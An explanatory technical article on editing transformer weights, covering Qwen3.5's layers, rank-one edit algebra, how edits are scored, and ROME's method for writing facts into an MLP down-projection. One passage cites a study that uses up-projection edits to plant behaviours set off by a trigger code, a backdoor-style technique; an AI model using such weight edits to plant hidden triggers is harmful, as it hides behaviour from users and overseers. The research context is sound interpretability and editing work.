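# Which linear layer to edit in a transformer, and why the MLP down-projection is a common choice

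## What are the linear layers of a transformer, and what counts as editing one?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for each possible next token. Almost everything it learned in training is stored in large matrices of numbers, called weights. A linear layer is one such matrix, which multiplies a vector to produce another. Model editing means changing some of those numbers directly, so that the model gives a new answer or stops an unwanted behavior, without retraining it from scratch.

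Most published edits change the down-projection matrix, the last linear layer in a part of the network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) or feed-forward network. Whether that is a good choice depends on what the other matrices do. Many papers use "layer" for a whole numbered unit of the network that contains half a dozen or more matrices. It is clearer to call that unit a block and to keep "linear layer" for a single matrix.

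### One token's path through a block

Two small models from Qwen, the language-model team at the Chinese company Alibaba, are good examples because researchers have edited both. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 24 blocks, according to its model card, and Qwen3.5-9B has 32, according to its configuration file. Counting from zero, the last block is block 23 in the smaller model and block 31 in the larger. Some papers, including *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), count from one, so their block numbers are one higher.

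The model first looks up the token in an embedding table and gets a vector, 1,024 numbers long in the smaller model and 4,096 in the larger. This vector starts the residual stream, the running sum that the network carries along at each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each part of a block "reads" it, meaning that a matrix multiplies a copy of the current vector, and then "writes" to it, meaning that the part adds its result to the sum. Whatever one part adds stays there unless a later part adds something that cancels it. For a vector $h$ entering a block, the two steps are

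$$h_{\text{mid}} = h + \text{Attention}(\text{norm}(h)), \qquad h_{\text{out}} = h_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(\text{norm}(h_{\text{mid}})).$$

The normalisation rescales the copy before each part uses it. Qwen's models use a version that divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out that one can fold such gains into the next matrix, so they seldom matter to the argument.

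Attention comes first, and it is the only part of a block that moves information from one position to another. It consists of several heads working in parallel. In each head a query projection, a key projection and a value projection turn the vectors in the stream into shorter ones. The head takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token up to and including itself, and converts these scores into weights that sum to one. It then averages the values with those weights:

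$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

The attention output projection then maps the heads' results back to the width of the stream. Qwen3.5-0.8B has eight query heads of width 256, so the projection takes 2,048 numbers in and puts 1,024 out, using a 1024 by 2048 matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this matrix can be split into blocks of columns, one for each head, and that each head can then be treated as adding its own vector to the stream. Counting from zero, head 6 corresponds to columns 1536 to 1791.

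Qwen3.5's query projection is twice the usual width, according to the documentation of TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting models. Half of its rows produce the queries, and the other half produce a gate that scales each head's output. Only every fourth block has attention of the kind just described. The other three in each group of four use Gated DeltaNet, which needs less computation and keeps a running summary of the text so far. Such mechanisms are called "linear attention" because their computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, not because of linear layers. The smaller model therefore has 24 down-projections but only six full-attention output projections, in blocks 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23.

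After attention comes the MLP, which works on each position separately. In its plain form it has two matrices. The up-projection turns the normalised vector $x$ into a longer vector, with one entry for each hidden unit. A simple non-linear function $g$ acts on each entry, and the down-projection brings the result back to the width of the stream:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\; g(W_{\text{up}}\, x).$$

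Newer models mostly use a gated form with three matrices, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested in several variants. The variant that Qwen3.5 uses, SwiGLU, is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\, x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\, x\big), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Suppose the up-projection gives some hidden unit the number 2. If the gate projection gives the same unit 3, the unit fires at about 5.7; if the gate projection gives −5, the unit fires at about −0.07 and is practically off.

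Shazeer cut the hidden width from 3,072 to 2,048 to offset the parameters added by the third matrix. The gated version still predicted missing text better than the plain one, with a log-perplexity of 1.636 against 1.677 (lower is better). Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". According to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026), the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families adopted the design.

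For editing, the gate complicates one end of the MLP and leaves the other alone. Two matrices now decide jointly how strongly a hidden unit fires, so a change to either has an effect that depends on the other. The down-projection still does what it did in the plain form. It multiplies a vector $a$ of hidden-unit activations, and the result is a weighted sum of its columns:

$$W_{\text{down}}\, a = \sum_j a_j\, W_{\text{down}}[:, j].$$

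Column $j$ is thus the vector that hidden unit $j$ adds to the stream when it fires. (Ferrando and colleagues write vectors as rows, so this column is a row in their formulas.) This sum is also why researchers describe the down-projection as a memory. The activations serve as a key that identifies a stored association, and the output vector is its value. These keys and values are unrelated to those in attention.

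After the last block adds its output to the vector $h$, a final normalisation rescales the result, and the output layer, or unembedding matrix $W_U$, converts it into a score for each of the 248,320 entries in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as $p = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h))$. Qwen3.5-9B has a separate matrix for the output layer, but Qwen3.5-0.8B reuses its embedding table, so changing how that model scores a token also changes how it represents the token as input.

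These widths determine the shapes. In the table, the first number in each shape is the length of the output vector, and the second is the length of the input vector.

| Linear layer | Qwen3.5-0.8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Query projection, with gate | 4096 × 1024 | 8192 × 4096 |
| Key projection; value projection (each) | 512 × 1024 | 1024 × 4096 |
| Attention output projection | 1024 × 2048 | 4096 × 4096 |
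| Gate projection; up-projection (each) | 3584 × 1024 | 12288 × 4096 |
| Down-projection | 1024 × 3584 | 4096 × 12288 |
| Output layer | 248320 × 1024 | 248320 × 4096 |

The attention rows apply to the full-attention blocks. In these blocks, only the attention output projection and the down-projection write directly to the residual stream. The other matrices affect the stream only through one of these two. The down-projection is larger, with about 50 million parameters in the 9B model, compared with 17 million for the attention output projection.

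### The two meanings of "final MLP projection"

The phrase "final MLP projection" can mean the last matrix of any block's MLP. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 24 of these, all down-projections. The phrase can also mean only the down-projection of the model's last block. The output of block 5's down-projection is added to the stream and passes through 18 more blocks, whose attention can carry it to other positions and whose MLPs can transform it. The output of the down-projection in block 23, the last block, goes through only the final normalisation and the output layer.

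Recent experiments make it easy to confuse the two senses of "final MLP projection". In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had an AI model edit the weights of both Qwen models to improve their scores on various tests. In three separate searches for a better mathematics score, the AI changed the same matrix of the smaller model, the down-projection of block 23. That matrix is final in both senses, because it is the last one in its MLP and belongs to the model's last block. In the 9B model, the AI changed the down-projection of block 24 for a test of general knowledge and that of block 31, the last block, for a test of science problems. Neither is the last linear layer of the whole model, since the output layer comes after them. Hu and colleagues did not allow the AI to edit the output layer, the embeddings or the final normalisation.

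Editing a linear layer involves two independent choices, which kind of matrix to change and which block to change it in. In block 23 of the smaller model, the AI altered the down-projection for mathematics, but for scientific coding it set to zero the columns of the attention output projection that belong to head 5. If one edit changes a down-projection in an early block and another changes an attention output projection in a late block, a difference in their results could come from either the matrix or the block. A fair comparison has to vary one and hold the other fixed.

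### What counts as an edit

*MuEdit* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines an edit in the usual way, as adding a change $\Delta$ to a chosen weight matrix $W$ so that the model then computes with $\widehat{W} = W + \Delta$. Because the change is in the stored weights, it applies to every later prompt from every user until someone restores the original weights.

Prompting and steering both leave the weights unchanged. Prompting changes the input. Steering adds a fixed direction (a steering vector) to the residual stream while the model runs, and the behaviour reverts once the addition stops. In *ManiEdit*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also distinguish a family of knowledge-editing methods that attach outside modules to a model and keep its original weights. The field counts these methods as editing, but they don't require choosing which existing matrix to rewrite.

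The number of "modified parameters" depends on the storage format as well as the edit, because rounding can erase small changes. Hu and colleagues' AI editor computed its changes at 32-bit precision and stored them in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Changes smaller than the gap between neighbouring storable numbers can therefore disappear. One of the mathematics edits was rank-one, meaning it added multiples of a single vector to the columns of the matrix. The computed edit covered all 3,670,016 entries, but only 1,037,572 of the stored numbers changed.

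There are several ways to find $\Delta$. Methods such as ROME, which rewrites one fact at a time, calculate it with a closed-form formula that fits the new association and disturbs others as little as possible. Fine-tuning builds it up in many small gradient steps that reduce the model's error on examples of the wanted behaviour. In weight-space programming, studied by Hu and colleagues, a language model inspects the weights, runs the target model on prompts of its choice and writes the change itself, without gradients.

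### How researchers score an edit

Researchers score edits on three properties. In an example from *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), the edit is meant to make the model complete "The president of the United States is" with "Joe Biden". Efficacy is whether the edited model gives that answer to that prompt. Generalisation is whether it also gives that answer to a rewording, such as "The current US president is named". Locality is whether the model behaves as before on other prompts, so that it still completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra". *HoReN* (2026) calls efficacy "reliability", and many papers call locality "specificity".

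Scoring also varies, which can change whether an edit counts as successful. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) uses two standard collections of test edits. On ZsRE, a set of questions, the new answer has to be the model's top choice. On CounterFact, a set of false statements for the model to adopt, the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. An edit could pass on CounterFact with the new answer at 2 per cent, the old one at 1 per cent and some third word much more probable than both.

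CounterFact tests locality with prompts about neighbouring subjects. In the presidential example, one such prompt would be "The president of France is". This is a harder test than asking for the capital of Australia, because an edit that attached the new name to presidents in general would fail it.

Papers also differ in how they test whether a model answers "as before". *HoReN* compares the edited model's output with the original model's, token by token, while the ZsRE test in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* compares it with the correct answer in the dataset. If the original model was wrong about the capital of Australia and the edited model makes the same mistake, the edited model gets a full score on the first test and zero on the second. The first test is the better measure of side effects because it counts only what the edit changed.

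The averages also differ. *HoReN* uses the geometric mean of its three scores, and *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* uses the harmonic mean, which a weak score lowers more. An edit with efficacy 1.0, generalisation 0.9 and locality 0.3 has a geometric mean of 0.65 and a harmonic mean of 0.55.

All three properties also apply to edits of behaviour, though less neatly than to edits of facts. *CounterMoral* (2026) edits moral judgements, for instance changing "neglecting duties demonstrates irresponsibility" to "neglecting duties demonstrates autonomy". For each edit, it tests locality on ten similar scenarios to see whether the edited model now produces "autonomy" where "irresponsibility" was the better word.

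An edit meant to improve reasoning cannot be tested with a single prompt, so Hu and colleagues let the AI editor work on one set of questions and scored the result on another set it had never seen. One candidate edit raised the 9B model's score by almost 30 percentage points on the mathematics questions the editor had used to find the edit, but lowered it by a third of a point on the unseen ones.

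## What does a change to each linear layer do?

The simplest edit to a weight matrix is a rank-one edit, which adds $u v^\top$, the product of a column vector and a row vector. If the matrix multiplies an input $x$, the edited matrix returns

$$(W + u v^\top)\,x = W x + (v \cdot x)\,u.$$

In every linear layer, the change adds some amount of the direction $u$ to the output, depending on how closely the input matches $v$. The layers differ in what kind of input $v$ has to match, and in what the network does to $u$ before it reaches the residual stream.

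### The down-projection

A down-projection takes the vector $a$ of hidden-unit activations as input, and its output is added directly to the residual stream. A rank-one edit $uv^\top$ to its weights therefore adds $(v \cdot a)\,u$ to the stream at each token. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) derives this column by column. The edit adds $v_j u$ to column $j$, so hidden unit $j$ writes an additional $a_j v_j\,u$ to the stream whenever it fires.

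Suppose an MLP has three hidden units. Their activations are $a = (2, 0, 1)$ on the target prompt and $b = (0, 3, 1)$ on an unrelated prompt, and the edit should add exactly $u$ to the output on the target. The smallest weight change that does this uses $v = a/(a \cdot a) = a/5 = (0.4, 0, 0.2)$. Then $v \cdot a = 1$, but $v \cdot b = 0.2$, so the edit also adds $0.2u$ on the unrelated prompt. This happens entirely because of the third unit, which is active on both prompts. With $v = (0.5, 0, 0)$, the edit still adds $u$ on the target but adds nothing on the unrelated prompt.

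The second choice improves locality but generalises less well. If a rewording of the target prompt has activations $(1, 0, 2)$, the first edit adds $0.8u$ to the layer's output and the second adds only $0.5u$. The second choice also requires knowing which units fire on unrelated prompts. Methods such as ROME estimate this from the covariance of activations over ordinary text.

Setting all but one entry of $v$ to zero gives a column edit, which changes what a single hidden unit writes. In one of the mathematics edits by Hu and colleagues, the AI editor subtracted a vector $u$ from column 507 of the last down-projection in Qwen3.5-0.8B, which changed the MLP's output by exactly $-a_{507}\,u$. A column edit can also rescale what the unit already writes. In the 9B model, the editor multiplied column 5032 of block 16 by −32, so the unit wrote its old vector with the sign flipped and 32 times the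 magnitude.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a gated hidden unit can have a strongly negative activation as well as a strongly positive one, because the up-projection supplies a factor of either sign. The unit's down-projection column therefore adds its vector in some contexts and subtracts it in others. An edit meant to push in one direction needs a unit whose activation keeps the same sign across the target prompts.

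Gerstner and Schütze also compared the direction each unit detects with the direction it writes in 12 models. Units tend to strengthen the direction they detect in early and middle blocks and weaken it in late blocks. Changing the sign of a unit's column reverses this effect, so the same operation can amplify a signal in one block and dampen it in another.

Some edits change many columns and still have rank one. Barry describes how GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, rewrote two down-projections to stop a small model from reasoning in circles. For a direction $u$ of length one, it replaced each chosen column $w_j$ by

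$$w_j - \alpha\,(u \cdot w_j)\,u.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the column no longer writes along $u$. With $\alpha = 6$, the value Astra settled on, a column that used to write +1 along $u$ now writes −5. Every column changes by a multiple of the same $u$, so this is the rank-one edit with $v_j = -\alpha\,(u \cdot w_j)$.

### The gate and up-projections

The gate and up-projections come before the nonlinearity, and an edit to either changes how strongly hidden units fire. The vectors that those units write stay the same. For an edit that adds $b r^\top$ to the up-projection, the MLP's output changes by

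$$(r \cdot x)\; W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot b\big).$$

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses edits of this form to plant behaviours that a trigger code sets off. Each edit has a read vector of 5,120 numbers and a write vector of 17,408. The factor $r \cdot x$ works as before, but the direction now depends on which gates are open at that token. It would be the fixed vector $W_{\text{down}}\,b$ only if all the gates were equally open.

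If a unit's up-projection outputs 2, raising that output to 3 adds 2.9 to the activation when the gate projection outputs 3, but lowers the activation by 0.03 when the gate projection outputs −5. For any one input, doubling the edit to the up-projection doubles its effect. The effect of an edit to the gate projection doesn't generally scale this way. With the up-projection output at 2 and the gate output at −5, adding 1 to the gate output lowers the activation by 0.08, while adding 8 raises it by 5.8.

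This makes gate edits hard to predict, but it also lets them produce sharper triggers. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave AI editors sixteen examples of a simple task, such as turning a word into its opposite, and asked them to make Qwen2.5-0.5B do the task with no examples in the prompt. The most legible edits rewrote a few nearly silent hidden units completely. In such a unit, the gate and up-projection rows both become $\alpha k$, where $k$ is a vector that detects the prompt format, and the down-projection column becomes $v/(\alpha\,\text{SiLU}(\alpha))$. (Here $v$ is the vector to write, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the unit responds.) The unit then adds

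$$\frac{(k \cdot x)\;\text{SiLU}(\alpha\, k \cdot x)}{\text{SiLU}(\alpha)}\; v,$$

which is exactly $v$ when $k \cdot x = 1$ and, for large $\alpha$, about $(k \cdot x)^2\, v$ when the match is positive but weaker. An input that matches half as well gets a quarter of the write, where a plain rank-one edit would give it half. The detector also protected ordinary text. A scripted version that added $v$ without a detector nearly tripled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and the version with a detector left perplexity unchanged.

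The sharp trigger generalised poorly. When the researchers put the same tasks in a question-and-answer format, accuracy fell to 13 per cent with one editor's edits, while the unedited model with examples in its prompt still reached 89 per cent. Part of the reason is that the editors had the test format in advance. When the researchers showed GPT-6 Astra four wordings and said they would score it on all of them, its edits averaged 78 per cent accuracy across the four, but accuracy on the original wording fell from 93 to 84 per cent.

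### The attention matrices

The attention output projection resembles the down-projection, except that its input is the vector $r_i$ of results that the heads have gathered from the text so far. In ordinary attention, a rank-one edit adds

$$(v \cdot r_i)\,u = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(v \cdot v_j)\Big)\,u$$

at position $i$. (In the plain case of a single head, $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$, and $v$ without a subscript is the edit's own key.) The amount of $u$ is thus an average over earlier tokens, weighted by attention. If $v$ is zero outside the 256 entries that belong to one head, only that head's contribution changes.

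Hu and colleagues' editor changed whole heads. In the 9B model, it set the columns of head 9 in block 23 to zero for a science test, which removed the head's contribution, and multiplied the same columns by 2.5 for a coding test. In the smaller model, it applied $O' = (I - 7uu^\top)\,O$ to the columns $O$ of one head, which multiplied the head's output along $u$ by −6 and left the perpendicular component unchanged.

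Editing the value projection changes the vector a head takes from each token, before the head averages these vectors. The edit is harder to confine to one query head. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, the value projection outputs 512 numbers, which make up two value heads of width 256. Eight query heads share these two, so changing one value head affects four query heads.

Editing a head's query or key projection changes which tokens the head draws on. Adding $b r^\top$ to the query projection changes the score between the current token $i$ and an earlier token $j$ by $(r \cdot x_i)(b \cdot k_j)/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, if we ignore position encoding and any normalisation of queries and keys. The attention weights must sum to one, so a token's weight depends on its score relative to the others, and adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. Adding 2 to one token's score raises its weight from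 0.5 to 0.88 if the head divides its attention equally between two tokens, but only from 0.98 to about 0.997 if the token already has nearly all the attention.

This separation limits how precise an attention edit can be. In small attention-only models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that copied from "keep" to complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Such a head must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". The queries and keys determine how much the head takes from "keep", but it takes the same information whether the current word is "in" or "at". An edit to the value or output projection that strengthens "mind" after "keep in" will also strengthen it after "keep at".

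Qwen3.5 has one more option, the gate rows in its query projection. Hu and colleagues' editor subtracted the same vector $g$ from all 256 gate rows of one head in the 9B model. This lowered every gate input of that head by $g \cdot x$, which reduced the whole head's output in contexts that matched $g$ without changing where the head attended.

### The final normalisation and the output layer

After the last block, the score of token $t$ is the sum over coordinates $i$ of $W_U[t,i]\,(1+\gamma_i)\,\hat h_i$, where $\hat h$ is the rescaled residual vector and $1+\gamma_i$ is the learned gain, which Qwen3.5 stores as $\gamma_i$. Changing $\gamma_i$ by $\delta$ shifts the score of every token $t$ by $\delta\,W_U[t,i]\,\hat h_i$. This edit has no key, so the new gain applies to every prompt.

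The output layer does allow a key, because adding a vector $d$ to row $t$ changes the score of token $t$ by the dot product of $d$ and the normalised final vector, and $d$ can in principle match some contexts and not others. But all the scores go through the same softmax, so raising one lowers the probability of every other token. The key also has to distinguish contexts using only the final vector, which has just 1,024 numbers in the smaller model and already determines the scores of the whole vocabulary.

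A down-projection edit can also affect every prediction, since every token passes through every MLP. It can leave most of them nearly unchanged only because $v \cdot a$ can be close to zero.

### The structural case for the down-projection

The down-projection is attractive to edit because the change in the MLP's output is exactly linear in the change to the weights, the layer's input is wide and selective, and its output enters the residual stream without further processing.

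The linearity is exact because the activations $a$ depend only on earlier blocks, on the attention in the same block, and on the gate and up-projections. The edit touches none of these. For a fixed text, one can record the activations once and calculate what any edit to that matrix will write at every token, without running the edited model. (When the model generates a different word as a result, the text itself changes and the calculation has to start again.)

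Barry used this to choose $v$ with a linear program. The constraints were $v \cdot a \le -\delta$ on tokens where the edit should push away from $u$, and $|v \cdot a| \le \varepsilon$ on tokens it should leave alone. Subject to these, Barry minimised the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries, which tends to set most of them to zero and so picks out a few columns. No $v$ satisfied every constraint, because the two groups of tokens overlapped too much for any single key to separate them perfectly, so Barry had to allow violations and penalise them.

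Editing the down-projection lets an editor choose a fixed output direction $u$ directly. Linearity alone does not distinguish the down-projection from the up-projection, where an edit is also linear for a given input but has no fixed output direction.

The key $v$ has 3,584 entries in Qwen3.5-0.8B, and the editor can choose each one. The editor can therefore set the write exactly on up to 3,584 tokens, provided their activation vectors are linearly independent. For a matrix that multiplies the residual vector, the limit is 1,024 tokens. The higher limit depends on the nonlinearity. If the up-projection alone produced the activations, all 3,584 would be linear combinations of the same 1,024 inputs and could separate no more contexts than those inputs can.

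There is experimental evidence for selectivity. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of components that lets Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, as in "The parents are", when all other components are held at their average values. They needed about 100 times fewer components when they chose among hidden-unit activations, which are the input of the down-projection, than when they chose among the coordinates of its output. With a better way of ranking components, about 200 hidden units reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. They suggest that this is because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately, which encourages single units to represent something. This doesn't apply to the coordinates of the residual stream, because one could rotate the stream and all the matrices that read from or write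 to it without changing the model's behaviour.

This shows that few hidden units matter for one grammatical task, but not whether those units stay inactive on other text, which locality requires. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, tested something closer to this. They set the smallest entries of various MLP vectors to zero and checked how many they could remove before a model lost more than 1 per cent of its accuracy. In the Gemma 3 models, they could remove the most from the input of the down-projection, more than from the MLP's input or the gate's output. They could generally remove more in larger models. But the small entries in current models are near zero, not exactly zero as they often were in older designs, so an edit will usually slightly affect the output on other text.

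Skianis and Likas measured how selectively completed edits to Qwen2.5-0.5B acted. Of 87 edits, 17 changed only a down-projection and used the existing hidden units. At the deepest edited block, these typically added 39 times as much to the residual stream on prompts in the task's format as on ordinary text. The ratio was 207 for the 32 edits that built their own detectors in the gate and up-projections. Existing activations were therefore fairly selective keys, though purpose-built ones were more selective. The comparison is loose because the editors chose which kind of edit to make.

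The third feature, direct access to the stream, is also relevant to training. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026), which studies low-rank fine-tuning, found that updates to the attention output projection and the down-projection concentrated in a few directions, and calls these matrices "residual writers". Updates to the gate and up-projections had little effect on behaviour. The paper attributes this to their lack of contact with the residual stream, but that cannot be the full explanation, because both multiply the normalised stream vector, as the key and value projections do in attention, and lack direct access only on the output side.

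### When an edit acts as a bias

The argument from selectivity fails for hidden units that fire at nearly the same strength all the time. If unit $c$ always has an activation close to $\mu$, adding $d$ to its column adds about $\mu d$ to the stream at every token, so the edit acts as a bias, a constant vector added to a layer's output. The third unit in the worked example, with an activation of 1 on both prompts, behaves this way.

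Qwen3.5's linear layers have no bias terms, but training can create a substitute through such a unit. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found this when fine-tuning a small number of weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B to cure the same reasoning loops. The largest gradients fell on a few columns in the first three blocks. These belonged to the output projection of the linear-attention part, which also writes directly to the stream, so the algebra is the same as for a down-projection. One of its inputs had a mean of −2.69 and a standard deviation of only 0.07. For a set $C$ of edited columns with changes $\Delta_{:,c}$ and mean inputs $\mu_c$, the edit should be equivalent to the constant vector

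$$\sum_{c \in C} \mu_c\, \Delta_{:,c}.$$

Syed tested the prediction by training only four such columns, then replacing that edit with three fixed vectors added to the original model, one for each block. On 96 mathematics problems, the original model scored 11.5 per cent, the edited model 42.7 and the model with the vectors 45.8. The match was good but incomplete, since the model finished its reasoning on 57 problems with the vectors and on 69 with the edit.

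A bias on the down-projection has the same effect as a steering vector. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) notes that in practice, gradients reach the two differently during training, because the bias is added before the MLP's output joins the residual stream and the steering vector is usually added after.

Whether adding a constant vector is enough depends on the task. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) compares two changes trained with reinforcement learning, either one constant vector per block or low-rank weight edits, whose output can vary with the input. On grade-school mathematics problems, the weight edits scored 2.7 to 5.5 percentage points higher in three of four models. In the fourth, which had already learned to follow instructions, the constant vectors scored 1.8 points higher. Much of the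 improvement therefore came from a shift that was the same for every token.

### What the structural case leaves out

The attention output projection shares two of the down-projection's three advantages. For a fixed text, its effect on the attention part's output is exactly linear, and it writes directly to the stream. Its input is narrower, with 2,048 numbers against the down-projection's 3,584 in Qwen3.5-0.8B. In most transformers, that input is also just an average of value vectors, with no entry-by-entry nonlinearity to make single entries selective, although Qwen3.5's output gate has a similar effect. Editing this layer does allow a change to what one head has gathered before it mixes with the rest of the stream. On structural grounds, the down-projection is the better choice of the two only when the edit needs a fine-grained key.

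The effect of an edit is linear only up to the edited matrix's output, because later blocks process that output nonlinearly. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some heads and hidden units partly serve to delete what earlier ones wrote. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) tracked the effect of a constant vector through Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One block later, the resulting shift still pointed in nearly the same direction at every token, with a cosine similarity to the average shift of at least 0.8. In later blocks the similarity fell but stayed above 0.3, so the direction of the shift varied more from token to token.

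The effect also depended on how many blocks remained after the vector was added. A vector added after the last block mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer. Putting "To" at the end of the prompt recovered about three quarters of that vector's benefit. A vector added one block earlier helped more, and much of its effect came from how the last MLP transformed it. When the researchers let this vector bypass the whole last block, accuracy fell to about the level reached with the vector added after that block.

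The effect of Syed's edit also depends on position. Writing all three constant vectors into a single column of the first block gave a score of about 21 per cent, less than half the score from writing one vector into a column in each of three blocks.

Later parts of the network can also counteract an edit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled a layer in the middle of a model, later layers made up for part of the loss. Some layers contributed more, and some MLPs erased less of the answer than usual. Only very late layers had almost no effect beyond their direct one, since little came after them. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) lists several kinds of heads and hidden units that researchers have found writing against the model's current answer.

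Even in the last block, the effect on the scores is not exactly linear, because the final normalisation divides by the size of the whole residual vector. Adding a large $u$ therefore shrinks everything else, and removing a component enlarges what remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that when an attention head is removed, this rescaling alone offsets around 30 per cent of the head's direct effect. That figure is an average across many layers, and the measure is noisy.

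## How is a fact written into a down-projection?

Most methods that write facts into a down-projection treat the matrix as a memory of keys and values. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best known of these methods, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which draws on two older ideas.

In 2021, Mor Geva and colleagues observed that an MLP can work as a key-value memory. In their reading, each hidden unit is a separate entry. The unit fires when the input matches its pattern, and its column of the down-projection is the value it returns.

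The other idea is the linear associative memory of Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson, which dates from 1972 and stores many pairs of vectors in one matrix. Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, explain the simplest version. For each key $k_i$ and value $m_i$, one adds the product $m_i k_i^\top$ to the matrix, so that

$$M = \sum_i m_i k_i^\top, \qquad M k_j = \sum_i (k_i \cdot k_j)\, m_i.$$

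(The letter $m$ stands for a value because $v$ already denotes the vector that an edit matches against its input.) If the keys are perpendicular and have length one, every term except $m_j$ vanishes, so the matrix returns $m_j$ exactly. If the keys overlap, it returns a mixture of values. The matrix can store more pairs than there are perpendicular keys, but with some error.

The two readings suggest different edits. If each hidden unit is an entry, an editor should find the few units responsible for a fact and rewrite their columns. If the layer is a linear memory, the key is the whole activation vector, and an edit can change every column a little. Damai Dai and colleagues took the first approach with Knowledge Neurons, a method that finds hidden units linked to a fact and adds word embeddings to their weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion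 parameters, using 7,500 CounterFact edits. The new answer became more probable than the old one in only 28.7 per cent of cases, up from 22.2 per cent before any edit. ROME, which takes the second approach, reached 100 per cent. The comparison may be unfair to Knowledge Neurons, because Dai and colleagues developed it on BERT, a model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text.

### How ROME finds the key and the value

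Suppose we want to edit a model so that it places the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, in Paris. To get the key that represents the Space Needle, ROME first runs the model on text ending with the name and records the input to the down-projection at the name's last token, in one middle block chosen by causal tracing. Because this input also depends on the words before the name, ROME averages it over 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens, which the model generates.

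Next, ROME looks for a value that makes the model answer "Paris". It uses gradient descent for this, but adjusts only a single vector $z$ and leaves the weights alone. It replaces the MLP's output at the name's last token with $z$, lets the rest of the model run on "The Space Needle is in downtown", and minimises

$$-\log P_z(\text{Paris} \mid \text{prompt}) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid \text{The Space Needle is a}) \,\big\|\, P(\cdot \mid \text{The Space Needle is a})\big),$$

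with the first term averaged over the random openings. The second term measures how far the model's continuation of "The Space Needle is a" has moved from the original, and so discourages a value that turns the tower into something else.

That term is necessary because the key identifies the subject but not which fact about it is needed. Attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the computation at the last token of "Space Needle" cannot depend on "is in downtown". The edited matrix will write the same value there even if the rest of the sentence is about the tower's height or its architect. The value therefore has to contain anything specific to location, which later blocks can use or ignore. The second term checks only one of the many other sentences that could follow.

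### The smallest change that links them

ROME now has a key $k_*$ and a value $m_*$, and many changes $\Delta$ would make the matrix map one to the other. It chooses the one that least alters the outputs for the keys already stored. If those keys are the columns of a matrix $K$, the problem is

$$\min_\Delta \|\Delta K\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (W+\Delta)\,k_* = m_*.$$

This is least squares with one equality constraint. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives $\Delta K K^\top = \Lambda k_*^\top$ for some vector $\Lambda$. With $C = KK^\top$, this becomes $\Delta = \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$, and the constraint then determines $\Lambda$:

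$$\Delta = \frac{(m_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

Meng, Bau and colleagues derive this formula by assuming that the trained $W$ is the best least-squares fit to the old pairs. Liang and colleagues state the objective in the form above, which gives the same formula without that assumption.

The edit adds a rank-one matrix $uv^\top$ to $W$. The vector $u = m_* - Wk_*$ is the difference between what the matrix should return for the key $k_*$ and what it returns now. The vector $v$ is $C^{-1}k_*$, scaled so that $v \cdot k_* = 1$, so the edit adds exactly $u$ to the output for $k_*$.

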